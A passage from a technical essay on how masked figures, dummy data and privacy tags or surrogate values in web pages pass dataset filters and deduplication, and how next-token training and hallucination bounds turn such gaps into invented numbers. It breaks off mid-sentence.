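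Essential-Web uses the same list more leniently. It rejects a page with more than ten listed words, unless a classifier identifies the page as mathematics or code. It would remove a report summary with eleven "xx" masks, but keep one with ten masks or one with fifty blanks.

Gopher's rules don't use the list. The table shows the measurements those rules use, for the sentence as it stands and with the gaps filled by invented figures (US$ 410 million and 5.2%).

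| Measure | Gopher's limit | With gaps | With figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average word length | 3 to 10 characters | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Words containing a letter | at least 80% | 91% | 83% |
| Common English words from the list | at least 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Hash signs or ellipses per word | at most 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The masked and unmasked versions both pass, but the masked one scores higher on the share of words containing a letter, because "xx%" counts as such a word and "5.2%" does not. The difference is larger in tables. In the row "North America xx xx xx", every word contains a letter, but with three real numbers the share falls to 40%. The Olmo 3 pipeline deletes lines with too many numeric characters, so it may also delete the row with real data and keep the masked one.

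Gopher's repetition rules can work against masks, however. One of them rejects a page if repeated ten-word phrases make up more than 10% of its characters. Suppose a summary has this line for each of three regions, with only the region's name changed:

"The Europe market was valued at US$ million in 2023 and will reach US$ million by 2030, at a CAGR of % over the forecast period."

After the region's name, all three lines are identical for 24 words, or about 117 characters. That makes about 350 repeated characters, which is more than 10% of any page shorter than 3,500 characters. Whether the page fails depends on its length and on how the program counts the first copy. Hojel and colleagues raised the limit for ten-word phrases to 50%, which such a page would rarely reach. If the numbers were there and differed between regions, no identical stretch would be longer than seven words, so the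 ten-word rule would find nothing.

The sentence makes the page more likely to pass FineWeb's filters, because it is long and ends in punctuation. FineWeb doesn't use C4's list of obscene terms, so the "xx" doesn't get the page removed either. The most likely reason for rejection is the table of contents. Market report pages often list dozens of chapter and company names on short lines without punctuation. If a page had 10 full sentences on separate lines and 90 lines of contents, only 10% of its lines would end in punctuation, and FineWeb would reject it even if the seller had filled in every figure.

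### Removing duplicates

Templates produce thousands of similar pages, so the step that removes near-duplicates may affect masked figures more than any rule about quality. Hojel and colleagues use a common method called MinHash. It reduces each page to 14 groups of nine numbers, calculated from the short phrases on the page. Two pages count as near-duplicates if all nine numbers match in at least one group. If *s* is the number of phrases the pages share, divided by the number that appear on either, the probability of a match is

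P(match) = 1 − (1 − *s*⁹)¹⁴

If two masked report summaries use the same template for different products and have an *s* of 0.8, the probability of a match is about 87%. When the seller fills in different figures on each page, each figure breaks up a few shared phrases. If that lowers *s* to 0.7, the probability drops to about 44%. The filter is therefore more likely to remove near-copies of masked pages than of completed ones.

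But this comparison runs separately on each crawl, and only exact copies are removed across all 101 crawls. The later edition of the signal peptide page, which has new dates and the same blanks, could therefore enter the collection again from a later crawl.

The method also compares whole pages. If a developer leaves Tiger Nixon's invented salary on a company website, the rest of that page may differ so much from the DataTables demonstration that the method keeps both pages, including both copies of the salary.

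### Filters that use a model

Some pipelines measure how well a simple language model predicts a page. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2020) popularised this with a model trained on Wikipedia that predicts each token from the few before it. The measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability the model gives each token. A low value means the text is easy for the model to predict.

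A single mask hardly changes a page's perplexity. If a model gives "xx" a probability of one in a million on a 500-token page, but would give a typical number one in a thousand, the mask adds ln(1,000), or about 6.9, to the total negative log probability. That is about 0.014 per token, which raises perplexity by 1.4%, far too little to separate good pages from bad. A false number also has little effect, because the model gives it about the same probability as the true one. Idahl and colleagues point out that fluent nonsense scores well under perplexity filtering, while code and technical writing score badly.

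Since 2024, most open pipelines have relied on classifiers, which are models trained to recognise good pages. For FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had Llama 3 rate the educational value of sample pages, trained a small classifier on those ratings and used it to select 1.3 trillion tokens. The DCLM-baseline dataset uses a classifier trained on example instructions and posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. It keeps the highest-scoring 10% of the documents left after earlier filtering.

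These classifiers score each page as a whole and don't check its figures, but they may still remove most market report pages because of their subject. Idahl and colleagues note that FineWeb-Edu favours education, history and science over business, travel and entertainment. The classifiers may therefore remove a company's accurate annual results along with the masked sales pages.

Educational classifiers may also favour pages with dummy data. A good tutorial on building a web table explains each step clearly, so a classifier would probably rate it highly, but its example table often lists made-up employees and salaries. C4's curly bracket rule would have removed many such pages, whereas Essential-Web's filters are deliberately lenient with code. This change seems likely to have increased the amount of dummy data, though no one has measured it.

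In *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026), Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues at Amazon tested how damaged text affects a model. They took pages from the second-highest quality level of a private web collection and trained models on subsets of pages that shared one value of an Essential-Web label, using 42.8 billion tokens per model. Pages labelled as cut off worsened results on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Pages with extraction faults had a similar but weaker effect.

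The study supports removing cut-off pages, but it didn't test whether models became more likely to invent figures or to be overconfident. The labels also cover much more than numbers. A model trained on articles that stop after three paragraphs may do worse because it has less to learn from.

Varshney and colleagues got better results by selecting pages whose content doesn't go out of date. Their scale puts quarterly business reports and product launches near the time-sensitive end, and scientific laws and how-to guides at the "completely evergreen" end. Their best filter keeps evergreen pages that also require some education and reasoning, about 10% of the data at that quality level. It improved scores in mathematics and coding and, to a lesser extent, general knowledge.

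Such a filter would probably remove the signal peptide page, because it is a market forecast and will soon be outdated. It would remove a statistics office's quarterly figures for the same reason. Tutorials, question-and-answer forums and software documentation make up about 43% of the evergreen tokens in the study, and less than 1% of the most time-sensitive ones. People also use invented names, prices and salaries on these kinds of pages to show how something works.

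To label pages quickly, Varshney and colleagues also built a classifier that processes at most the first 512 tokens of each page. This works well for judging whether a page is time-sensitive, but the classifier can't detect masks after that point.

### What current pipelines do

Current open pipelines mostly combine these methods. Developers remove duplicates, apply loose rules about length and repetition, and use classifiers to choose among the remaining pages. Olmo 3 and Essential-Web both broadly follow this pattern. Strict rules like C4's have lost favour, partly because they discard good text. Idahl and colleagues cite Nemotron-CC's finding that standard rules removed 18% of high-quality tokens, and that models did better when the developers switched the rules off for pages the classifiers rated highly. A masked figure on a well-written page then has even fewer filters to pass.

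The choice of extraction program also affects which pages pass, as Li and colleagues showed by comparing three programs. The Decoder's *Current language model training leaves large parts of the internet on the table* reports that, in their work, a single program accounted for at least 60% of the surviving pages for about 27% of web domains. It also reports that combining the output of all three gave up to 71% more tokens, while benchmark scores stayed the same. Combining outputs recovers tables that one program would have lost, but may also let in pages that another damaged.

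### Cleaning and rewriting

A page-level filter keeps or rejects a whole page, so some developers now use language models to clean individual lines. In *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter had GPT-4o mini label the lines of 20,000 FineWeb documents and trained a smaller classifier to find low-quality lines in the rest. Small models trained on the cleaned text did better on a common-sense test, even with up to 25% less data. In an earlier method, *Programming Every Example* (2024), a small model writes short commands to edit each document, such as deleting certain lines or replacing a string.

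Deleting a line can remove the words that identify a number as false. If a cleaning program deletes "Sample data for demonstration only" as clutter, the rows below it will look like real records.

Rewriting is riskier because the model produces new text. Developers use it to turn messy pages into clear prose, which can make training more efficient. Idahl and colleagues cite a result from BeyondWeb, a method for rewriting web documents, in which training was 7.7 times faster.

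MegaMath Web Pro is a collection of mathematics web pages rewritten by Llama 3.3. In a comparison by Hojel and colleagues, a model given extra training on it answered 27.3% of questions correctly on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. A model trained on the top tenth of the original MegaMath web pages scored 9.8%. The rewritten collection had also gone through a stronger mathematics classifier, so rewriting doesn't explain the whole difference. A model trained on FineMath, which uses that classifier without rewriting, scored 26.4%.

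A model rewriting the signal peptide sentence could keep the masks, omit the size and growth rate, or write that the page doesn't give them. It could also insert a plausible value, especially if it is instructed to write polished, encyclopaedic prose. Inserting a value would make the sentence worse training data than the original, because it would replace an obvious gap with a false figure that no later filter could recognise.

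No published study seems to measure how often this happens with masked figures. The closest evidence is Amsalem and Berger's email test, in which models asked to recover hidden addresses sometimes gave wrong ones. But a rewriting prompt usually doesn't ask the model to fill in what is hidden.

Existing checks on rewritten text are limited. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini and colleagues compared the meaning of original and rewritten passages by measuring the similarity of their embeddings. This check can show that a passage is still about signal peptides, but replacing "xx%" with "5.2%" would probably barely change the score. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025), who used rewriting on a large scale for *Nemotron-CC*, acknowledge that they didn't verify whether the new text was accurate or faithful to the original.

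A simple program could catch most invented values by listing every number in the rewritten text and flagging any that doesn't appear in the original. It would raise some false alarms, for example when the model rounds a figure, converts miles to kilometres or writes "a dozen" as 12. It would also miss numbers that were already false in the original, such as a scrambled price or a salary from a demonstration table, if the model copied them correctly.

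## Tags and fake values that dataset builders insert

Web pages contain email addresses, phone numbers and bank details, and a language model can memorise them and repeat them to strangers. Many dataset builders therefore replace these details before training, either with a visible tag, such as "EMAIL" or a row of asterisks, or with a realistic fake, called a surrogate value. In both cases, the original page usually had a correct value.

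NAV, Norway's labour and welfare agency, describes several ways to remove personal details from text in its guidance. Asterisks or "XXX" show only that something is missing. A label such as "PERSON" also shows the type of detail, and numbered labels keep different people apart. An editor can also use a pseudonym or a generalisation, such as "in her forties" instead of "42". NAV recommends whichever option best balances privacy with usefulness for the task.

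### FineWeb's replacement step

After filtering FineWeb's pages and removing duplicates, Hugging Face searched the text for email addresses using regular expressions, which are formulas that describe patterns of characters. A pattern for email addresses typically matches a run of permitted characters, an @ sign and a domain name. Hugging Face replaced each match with a surrogate, either email@example.com or firstname.lastname@example.org.

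These surrogates are similar to tags. Their domains are reserved for examples, so the addresses can't belong to a real person. They also recur unchanged across many sites, like Cloudflare's mask for email addresses, so a model can learn to recognise them.

FineWeb's fake IP addresses are more convincing. An IP address identifies a device on the internet, and the older form is four numbers from 0 to 255 joined by dots. If text matches this pattern and the address belongs to a public network, FineWeb's software replaces it with one of six fixed addresses, such as 22.214.171.124. Hugging Face generated the six at random and checked that none responded to a ping, a short message that tests whether a machine is reachable. But some machines ignore pings, and an unused address can come into use later.

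Nothing marks FineWeb's six replacement IP addresses as fake. They can also change what a page means. If a security report lists ten attacking servers by IP address, at least two of them must end up with the same address.

Builders of code datasets have chosen safer replacements. *SantaCoder* (2023), which describes a model for writing program code, replaces each email address with five random characters at example.com. GitLab follows the same approach in *Redact PII during data preprocessing*. It also replaces public IP addresses with private ones, which work only inside a local network and so can't point to a stranger's server. It leaves well-known addresses unchanged, such as 8.8.8.8, the address of a Google service that appears in many tutorials on network settings. Unless FineWeb's code makes the same exception, such a tutorial in the dataset would contain a wrong address.

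FineWeb's email pattern also missed some addresses. In *is this published dataset finished PII process too?*, kimcando asked Hugging Face about two that seemed to have been missed. One was email@example.com, which a maintainer said in May 2024 was already a surrogate for another address. The other was a real address in capital letters. The maintainer confirmed that the pattern didn't cover capitals and promised a fix. The next version, released that month, reprocessed 11 crawls because of an unrelated fault, but not the 2016 crawl that contained the missed address.

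Patterns can also match too much, and Hugging Face left phone numbers unchanged because so many of the matches were false. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) describes detectors that check the surrounding text for signs of part numbers and ISBNs (book identification numbers) before they count digits as an IP address or phone number. *What's In My Big Data?* also screens out ISBNs. A false match matters more with a surrogate than with a tag, because the surrogate puts a wrong number where the text had a correct one.

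### Tags in open training collections

*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an English collection of three trillion tokens. If a web document contains up to five email addresses, IP addresses or phone numbers, the software used to build the collection replaces each one with a tag, such as "EMAIL_ADDRESS" between vertical bars. It deletes documents that contain six or more. The software tagged 0.02% of documents and deleted another 0.001%. In the finished collection, 0.02% of the 3.7 billion web documents would be about 750,000.

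Soldaini and colleagues also trained small models to compare tags with deletion. The choice made no difference to performance, which they had expected because it affects so little text. They tested skills such as question answering and common-sense reasoning, but not whether a model invents contact details.

*Apertus* (2025), which presents an open Swiss model trained on 15 trillion tokens, also uses tags, except in mathematics and code, where the patterns match too many harmless strings. Much of its English text comes from versions of FineWeb, in which many personal details had already been replaced with surrogates. The surrogate email@example.com and the six IP addresses also fit the patterns, so the Apertus software should have turned them into tags. This would remove the false values without restoring the originals.

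In the training data for ELMOD, a recent German-language model, tags also appear in program code. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports that the model's builders ran Presidio, a Microsoft tool for finding personal details, on all of the training text.

| Collection or model | Details replaced | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Email addresses, public IP addresses | Two fixed email addresses, six fixed IP addresses |
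| Dolma | Email addresses, IP addresses, phone numbers | Tags between vertical bars |
| Apertus | Email addresses, IP addresses, international bank account numbers | Tags such as "email-pii" in angle brackets |
| ELMOD | Email addresses, phone numbers, bank account numbers, credit card numbers | Tags such as "IBAN" in angle brackets |

All four target details with a fixed format, which regular expressions can find quickly. Soldaini and colleagues judged model-based detectors too slow for a collection of Dolma's size. People's names, market sizes and growth rates stay in the text unless a pattern matches one by mistake. In web collections, these steps therefore affect contact details much more than statistics.

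### Medical notes with tags or surrogates

Medical notes contain many more replaced values, including dates and ages. MIMIC-III is a widely used collection of about two million notes on intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. Its builders replaced personal details with tags that name the type of detail, such as `[**Doctor Last Name**]`. The 11.2 million tags make up about 6% of the characters in the notes.

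Landes, Chaise and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification*, tested whether surrogates would make better training text. They copied the notes and had a program replace each tag according to its type:

- for a date, a random day between 2010 and 2022
- for a surname, one from a list of 162,252, with common names more likely
- for a hospital, one from a list of 4,826
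- for an age, a random number from 1 to 110
- for a phone number, ten random digits
- for a tag without a clear type, a guess by GatorTron, a medical language model that receives the rest of the sentence

Dates were by far the largest group, with 4.4 million tags. According to Landes and colleagues, the random generators don't use the rest of the note, so a newborn's record could give the patient's age as 80, or a discharge date could fall before the admission date.

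They then continued training two existing models, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa, each in two sizes. They trained one version of each model on the notes with tags and another on the notes with surrogates. These models are encoders, which learn to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. The results may not carry over directly to chatbots, whose models learn to continue a text.

When Landes and colleagues hid the doctor's name after "Delivering OB: Dr.", the large RoBERTa model trained on tags filled the gap with an asterisk, and the one trained on surrogates filled it with "Jones". For a hidden admission date, the model trained on tags produced a bracket and a few stray digits, and the one trained on surrogates produced "2011 - 9 - 9". Neither model had any basis for an answer, but this is visible only in the output of the model trained on tags.

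For the main test, all the models received further training on a separate set of 1,304 medical records in which people had labelled the personal details. They then had to find such details in records they hadn't seen. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of flagged details that were correct with the share of real details that the model found. Each type of detail has equal weight in the average.

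| Model | Trained on tags | Trained on surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa base | 97.66 | 97.49 |
| RoBERTa large | 98.40 | 98.20 |
| XLM-RoBERTa base | 96.88 | 97.24 |
| XLM-RoBERTa large | 97.69 | 97.99 |

Surrogates led to higher scores than tags for XLM-RoBERTa but lower scores for the large RoBERTa model, and the difference for RoBERTa base wasn't statistically significant. Landes and colleagues had expected surrogates to do better. All the gaps are under half a point. RoBERTa base scored 97.22 without extra training on medical notes, and slightly higher after training on either version of them.

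The errors suggest that surrogates taught the large RoBERTa model more about names. Unlike the model trained on tags, it recognised "Gleason" as the name of a scoring system for prostate cancer. But it more often mistook other terms for hospitals, including Medtronic, a maker of medical devices, and TSH, a hormone. Landes and colleagues acknowledge that poor surrogates can harm a model's later performance.

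The study is the closest available comparison of visible gaps with invented values in training text. However, a model can find personal details without stating facts, so the scores don't measure how often either kind of training leads to invented answers.

### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can use context to decide whether a number is private. *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind method in which a model rewrites each piece of text without its private details and keeps the rest.

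They tested it on more than 20,000 sentences with 108 kinds of personal detail. A program generated realistic values, such as passport numbers, and inserted each into a sentence that leaked it. For numeric details, it also put the same digits into a harmless sentence. For example, 81404096586 appeared once as a Croatian personal ID and once as the number of planets in a galaxy. They instructed the model to replace private numbers with "obviously fake" ones of the same length, such as 12345, and to leave every other number unchanged. In this example, the model changed the ID to 12345678910 and left the number of planets as it was.

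Gemini Pro 1.5 removed 99% of the private details (its recall), compared with 53% for a commercial detection service. Its precision, the share of changed numbers that really were private, was 0.80, against 0.52 for the service. Each number appeared in one private and one harmless sentence, so these averages give a rough estimate of how many harmless numbers each method changed:

share of harmless numbers changed ≈ recall × (1 − precision) / precision

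This is about 25% for Gemini and 49% for the detection service. In real training text, each of these changes would replace a correct figure with a false one or a gap.

The test is deliberately hard, because its harmless numbers are long strings of digits without commas, modeled on the formats of real IDs. A growth rate of 3.1% looks nothing like a passport number, so ordinary statistics should be mistaken for private numbers much less often. But the web contains far more harmless numbers than private ones, so even a low error rate would damage many of them.

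Smaller models found nearly as many private details but changed more harmless numbers. Giving a model a few worked examples helped, but if all the examples contained private details, adding more lowered precision. Jiang and colleagues reversed this drop by making half the examples harmless. After further training on 10,000 sentences, one small model outperformed Gemini Pro 1.5. Using a small model saves computation, which matters because rewriting a dataset can take up to about a third of the computation needed to train on it.

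In a further experiment, Jiang and colleagues used realistic surrogates. They had a model invent 10,000 companies, each with a current and an incoming chief executive, and treated the incoming one's name as private. Their instructions for the rewriting were the opposite of the earlier ones: "Absolutely do not use generic placeholder text." For example, the rewriting changed the name of Anantara Consulting's incoming chief executive from Samuel Chen to Isabella Rodriguez.

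They then trained small Gemini models to answer questions about the companies. A model trained on the original text answered 32% of the public questions and 26% of the private ones correctly. A model trained on the rewritten text answered 25% and 0% correctly. A model trained on the detection service's output scored 0% on both, because the service removed all personal names.

The model kept most of the public knowledge and never gave a private name, which is a clear success for privacy. But any wrong name counts as a success in this test, and Jiang and colleagues don't report what the model answered instead. Its training text stated the name Isabella Rodriguez as plainly as any real executive's, so the model probably gave false names with no sign of doubt.

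### Weighing tags against surrogates

Surrogates have an important privacy advantage because detectors make mistakes. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (Graehl, 2026) compared several detectors on human-labelled text in seven languages. Graehl's own detector did best, with an F1 score of 88.2, and Presidio scored 61.4. Those scores include names and places, which are harder to find than email addresses, but detectors will miss some real details in any large dataset.

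Suppose a detector finds 95 of the 100 phone numbers in a set of records. If those 95 are replaced with tags, anyone can see that the remaining five are real. Replacing them with realistic fake numbers makes it hard to tell which five are real.

This protection depends on varied surrogates. FineWeb uses the same two email addresses and six IP addresses throughout, so a snooper can ignore them and find the address in capital letters as easily as if the replacements were tags.

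Surrogates also keep the text natural, so a model can learn how names and dates normally appear in sentences. *KLUE* (2021), a set of Korean language tests and models, reports a trade-off between removing personal details and model performance, so it used pseudonyms for 16 kinds of detail in its training text. Surrogates don't make text fully realistic, though. Graehl warns that the names and formats in public medical collections differ from those in real records.

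The harm a false value does depends on what it replaces. A model shouldn't learn a private person's email address or bank account number in any case, so a fake one does little harm unless it happens to belong to somebody else, as a random phone number might. False ages, dates and hospitals can do more harm because other facts depend on them. If a program assigns ages at random, the model may learn false links between age and illness, and a reader couldn't find the cause in the text.

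Tags avoid this problem, but they can appear in a model's output, as the asterisks did in the test by Landes and colleagues. These tags are easier to correct than false values because a developer can search for a known tag and block it. Too many tags also make a text hard to use, which Graehl counts as a serious harm in itself, for instance when an insurance processor can no longer interpret a medical record correctly.

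The law can narrow the choice. As Graehl notes, American health privacy rules list the identifiers that must be removed, and European law distinguishes pseudonymised data from anonymous data. Where the rules allow it, NAV's option of generalising a value avoids both a gap and a false value. For a patient who is 42, "in her forties" is still true and reads naturally. Account numbers and email addresses have no such vaguer version, so they still need a tag, a surrogate or deletion.

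## What next-token training does with a missing or false number

In pretraining, a model learns to predict masks, tags and numbers in the same way, from the words before them. The effect of a missing or false number therefore depends on how often the mask, tag or false number follows particular words. For an idealised model, simple arithmetic can predict that effect.

### The loss and its minimum

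Training reduces the next-token loss, which is the average over the training text of

−ln *q*(*y* | *x*)

Here *x* is the prefix (the text so far), *y* is the token that comes next, and *q* is the probability the model gives that token. The loss is zero if the probability is 100%, and 4.6 if it is 1%.

Suppose 30% of the sentences that reach the words "at a CAGR of" continue with "xx" and the rest continue with a number. Leaving aside which number it is, the average loss at this point depends on the probability the model gives to "xx":

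| Probability of "xx" in the model | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 0.76 |
| 30% | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.69 |

The loss is lowest at 30%, the actual share in the text. The same is true of any prefix. If P(*y* | *x*) is how often *y* follows *x* in the training text, the average loss after *x* is

−Σ P ln *q* = −Σ P ln P + Σ P ln(P / *q*)

where each sum covers all possible next tokens. The first sum on the right doesn't depend on the model. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, and it is zero only if *q* equals P for every token. The best possible model therefore reproduces the conditional distribution of the training text, which is how often each token follows each prefix.

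*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes this kind of loss as a measure of coverage, because a model needs to cover as much of the text's variety as possible to do well on it.

Real models only approach the minimum loss. Most long prefixes occur once, so a model has to generalise from similar ones. Nakkiran and colleagues use the same link between calibration and low loss to explain why base models are well calibrated. This suggests that the approximation is useful, though their tests used only four sets of questions.

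### Mixing clean and defective text

Suppose that a share *a* of the training text is defective. Let P_n describe the defective text and P_c the clean text. The probability of finding the prefix *x* followed by *y* in the mixture is

*a* P_n(*x*) P_n(*y* | *x*) + (1 − *a*) P_c(*x*) P_c(*y* | *x*)

Dividing this by the total probability of the prefix gives the prediction with the lowest loss:

(1 − *w*) P_c(*y* | *x*) + *w* P_n(*y* | *x*)

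*w* = *a* P_n(*x*) / (*a* P_n(*x*) + (1 − *a*) P_c(*x*))

The weight *w* is the probability that a text is defective, given how it begins. If 5% of the text is defective, *w* takes these values:

| How likely the prefix is | *w* |
|---|---|
| Equally likely in defective and clean text | 0.05 |
| Ten times likelier in defective text | 0.34 |
| Impossible in defective text | 0 |
| Impossible in clean text | 1 |

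A page in the old *Spiegel* cipher is gibberish from its first word. No ordinary sentence begins that way, so in this model *w* is zero after an ordinary prefix and the gibberish doesn't change the prediction. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, also assume that noise and clean text share no prefixes. In their experiments, 5% random noise raised the loss on clean text by only about 0.2%. Real training still uses computation on the gibberish.

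A scrambled price or a dummy figure has a different effect when it follows ordinary wording. The words "The price is" are about as likely on a shop page with scrambled digits as on any other, so the scrambled pages have a weight of about 0.05 after those words, and the model moves 5% of its probability to false prices. This shift is small for a well-documented price, because the true value still gets most of the probability. If the only page about a product has a scrambled price, the model has no true value to learn.

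Context can help a model separate false figures from real ones. If the words "Sample data" are 200 times as likely to appear on pages with dummy figures as on pages with real ones, *w* rises to about 0.91 after them, so the model mostly predicts dummy values there. If every dummy table carried that label, *w* would be zero after any prefix without it, and the dummy figures would do no harm in ordinary sentences. A cleaning program that deletes the labels but keeps the tables could raise *w* from 0 to 0.05 after those prefixes, even though it leaves every number unchanged.

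Unusual content can have the same effect as a label. Few texts other than copies of the DataTables demonstration mention Tiger Nixon, so the model should learn to give the invented salary a high probability after that name without making it much more likely after other names.

### Filling a number slot from its context

A model can produce a plausible figure without having read it. In *An Empirical Investigation of Contextualized Number Prediction*, Spokoyny and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2020) trained models to predict hidden numbers from the rest of the sentence. Their texts included 306,065 financial news and blog articles. In one example, the model has to predict "2 trillion" in a sentence that also contains "thirty million".

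Simple bell curves fitted these numbers badly, because a few are enormous and the units are often unclear. Models did better when they could spread their probability over several separate ranges, such as thousands and billions. One of the measures only checks whether the prediction has the right power of ten, so it would count a false figure of $410 million as correct if the true figure were $900 million.

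Spokoyny and Berg-Kirkpatrick discarded sentences without numbers, and their models can only output a number. This suits their purposes, which include spotting typing errors. It is also an extreme version of what happens if a developer removes every masked sentence from a training set, since their models can't leave the slot empty.

### A constructed example

To see how deleting masks affects a model, suppose the training text has 1,000 sentences of the form "The global … market was valued at US$ …", each about a different obscure market. Of these, 600 have real figures, 300 have masks and 100 have dummy figures.

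The model then receives the beginning of the same sentence for a market that isn't in the training text. If the market's name offers no clue about which comes next, the model's best prediction is a probability of 0.70 for a number, because 700 of the 1,000 sentences have one, and 0.30 for a mask.

Suppose also that a guessed number is right 1% of the time, and that half of the masks are "xx" and half are blanks. The table shows what the model would produce for unseen markets after different kinds of cleaning.

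| Training text | Mask | Right number | Wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 sentences | 30% | 0.7% | 69.3% |
| Without the dummy figures | 33.3% | 0.7% | 66.0% |
| Without the "xx" sentences | 17.6% | 0.8% | 81.5% |
| With a fifth of the masks replaced by invented figures | 24% | 0.8% | 75.2% |
| Without any masked sentences | 0% | 1% | 99% |

Deleting all the masked sentences makes the model give a number with probability 1.00, up from 0.70. The deletion adds no information about the unseen markets, but the model now gives a wrong figure 99% of the time instead of about 69%. The third row resembles the effect of C4's list of obscene terms, which matches "xx" but not blanks. The fourth row shows what could happen if a language model rewrote the pages and filled in some of the gaps.

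Removing the dummy figures has a much smaller effect on unseen markets, because the model also learns from the 600 real figures that a number belongs in the slot. But for the 100 markets with dummy figures, removing them takes away false values that the model could memorise.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The name gives no clue.** If sellers mask obscure markets more often than well-known ones, a model can learn to produce more masks for obscure names.
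- **The request looks like the template.** A user's question may resemble a forum post more than a sales page, so the model may follow the habits of forum posts.
- **No other text teaches the model about missing figures.** In a real training set, phrases such as "no estimate is available" would remain after the masked pages had gone, so the probability of a number wouldn't reach exactly 1.00.
- **A guess is rarely right.** The 1% figure is for an exact value. More guesses would count as right if the user only needed the order of magnitude.
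- **The model has had no post-training and can't search.** Either could change how it responds to a figure it hasn't learned.

The table assumes that a system samples tokens according to the model's probabilities, but many systems can instead pick the most likely token every time. Suppose all 300 masks are "xx", which is a single token, and the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. By Benford's law, about 30% of numbers begin with 1, the most common first digit, so 1 gets a probability of about 0.21, less than the 0.30 for "xx". A system that always picks the most likely token would therefore write "xx" for every unseen market. If a developer deleted the masked sentences, it would write a number for every unseen market instead.

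Longer outputs can make the problem worse. During training, each prefix comes from real text, but in use a model continues its own output, and *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* notes that errors accumulate as it does. A seller that masks the market size will usually mask the growth rate too. But once the model has invented "US$ 410 million", the prefix looks like a page with unmasked figures, so the model is less likely to write a mask later and may invent the remaining figures too.

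### Why true text can still produce false statements

The model in the example would produce false numbers even without the dummy figures. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala prove a general version of this result. They consider arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from rules or other facts. One example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. They assume that each training document states at most one fact, that the training data contains no false statements, and that plausible false statements far outnumber true ones.

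The proof uses a method that Alan Turing developed and I. J. Good published in 1953 for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose 20% of the statements in a large collection appear exactly once. If someone took one statement out at random, there would be a 20% chance that the rest of the collection didn't contain it. The next statement from the same source should therefore be new about 20% of the time.

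A model that only repeated statements from its training set would give new statements no probability, even though they make up 20% of further text, so it would be miscalibrated by 0.2. A calibrated model has to give new statements about 20% of its probability. It can't distinguish the true ones from other plausible ones, most of which are false, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

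With probability at least 99% over the choice of training text, Kalai and Vempala show that

false statement rate ≥ *m* − miscalibration − 300 × facts / falsehoods − 7 / √*n*

where *m* is the share of training statements that appear once and *n* is the number of documents. "Facts" and "falsehoods" are the numbers of true and false plausible statements. They also describe a nearly calibrated model whose rate of false statements is at most *m*, so no proof could raise the bound much in general.

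The formula works best when false statements vastly outnumber true ones, as with sandwiches. A person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so for birthdays the third term is about 0.82. With an *m* of 20%, the bound would be below zero and therefore useless.

Kalai and colleagues fixed this problem in their 2025 paper, and added prompts and the option of answering "I don't know". Their bound, which also holds with probability at least 99%, is

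error rate ≥ *s* − 2 / *E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N* − δ

Here *s*, the singleton rate, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training text divided by the number of training examples, *N*. *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ is the miscalibration. For birthdays, *E* is 364. If *s* is 20%, *N* is one billion and δ is zero, at least 18.9% of the model's responses will be wrong. With only 10,000 examples, the term with *N* is about 0.90, which also makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

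Unlike birthdays, country capitals appear many times in the training text, so their singleton rate is close to zero. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect errors about them, and models rarely make any.

The birthday bound comes from a more general argument about telling valid statements from errors. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are random errors. The model classifies a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the total number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

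error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*| / |*E*| − δ

where |*V*| is the number of valid statements. If a model can't tell valid birthdays from invented ones at all, it misclassifies half of them, and twice one half is 1. Spelling has patterns that a model can learn, so the misclassification rate is low and the bound allows few errors.

They also explain why ordinary training makes δ small. Suppose we multiplied the probabilities of all statements above the threshold by the same factor, then rescaled the total to 1. The size of δ equals how steeply the loss changes as that factor moves away from 1. Unless δ is zero, a small change to the factor in one direction would reduce the loss, and training tends to find such changes.

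A model that always answers "I don't know" never makes a false statement, and neither does one that only copies true documents from its training set. Both predict new text badly, so next-token training moves away from them.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory with lists of film facts, each giving an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They trained simple models on 10,000 true lists at a time and varied how often the lists were repeated. The models predicted each item only from the one before it. As the share of lists that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false lists in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is why the output could contain fewer false lists than the share of lists that appeared once would alone suggest.

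They also fine-tuned language models on biographies. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced false statements by up to 40%, and the reduction was significant in six of eight set-ups. The repetition worsened the models' calibration to the text by making them overconfident about what they had already seen, which left less probability for invented statements.

### Masks as abstentions

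*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is a revised version of their earlier paper, published in *Nature*. In its model, the training text answers each question with probability α and otherwise abstains, which counts as valid. A mask isn't quite the same as "I don't know", but it counts as a valid abstention if a reader accepts an empty slot as an honest response.

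The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), describes a perfectly calibrated model for this setting. If it has seen no answer to a question, it abstains with probability 1 − α and otherwise picks one of the possible answers at random. With *R* possible answers, the probability of a wrong one is

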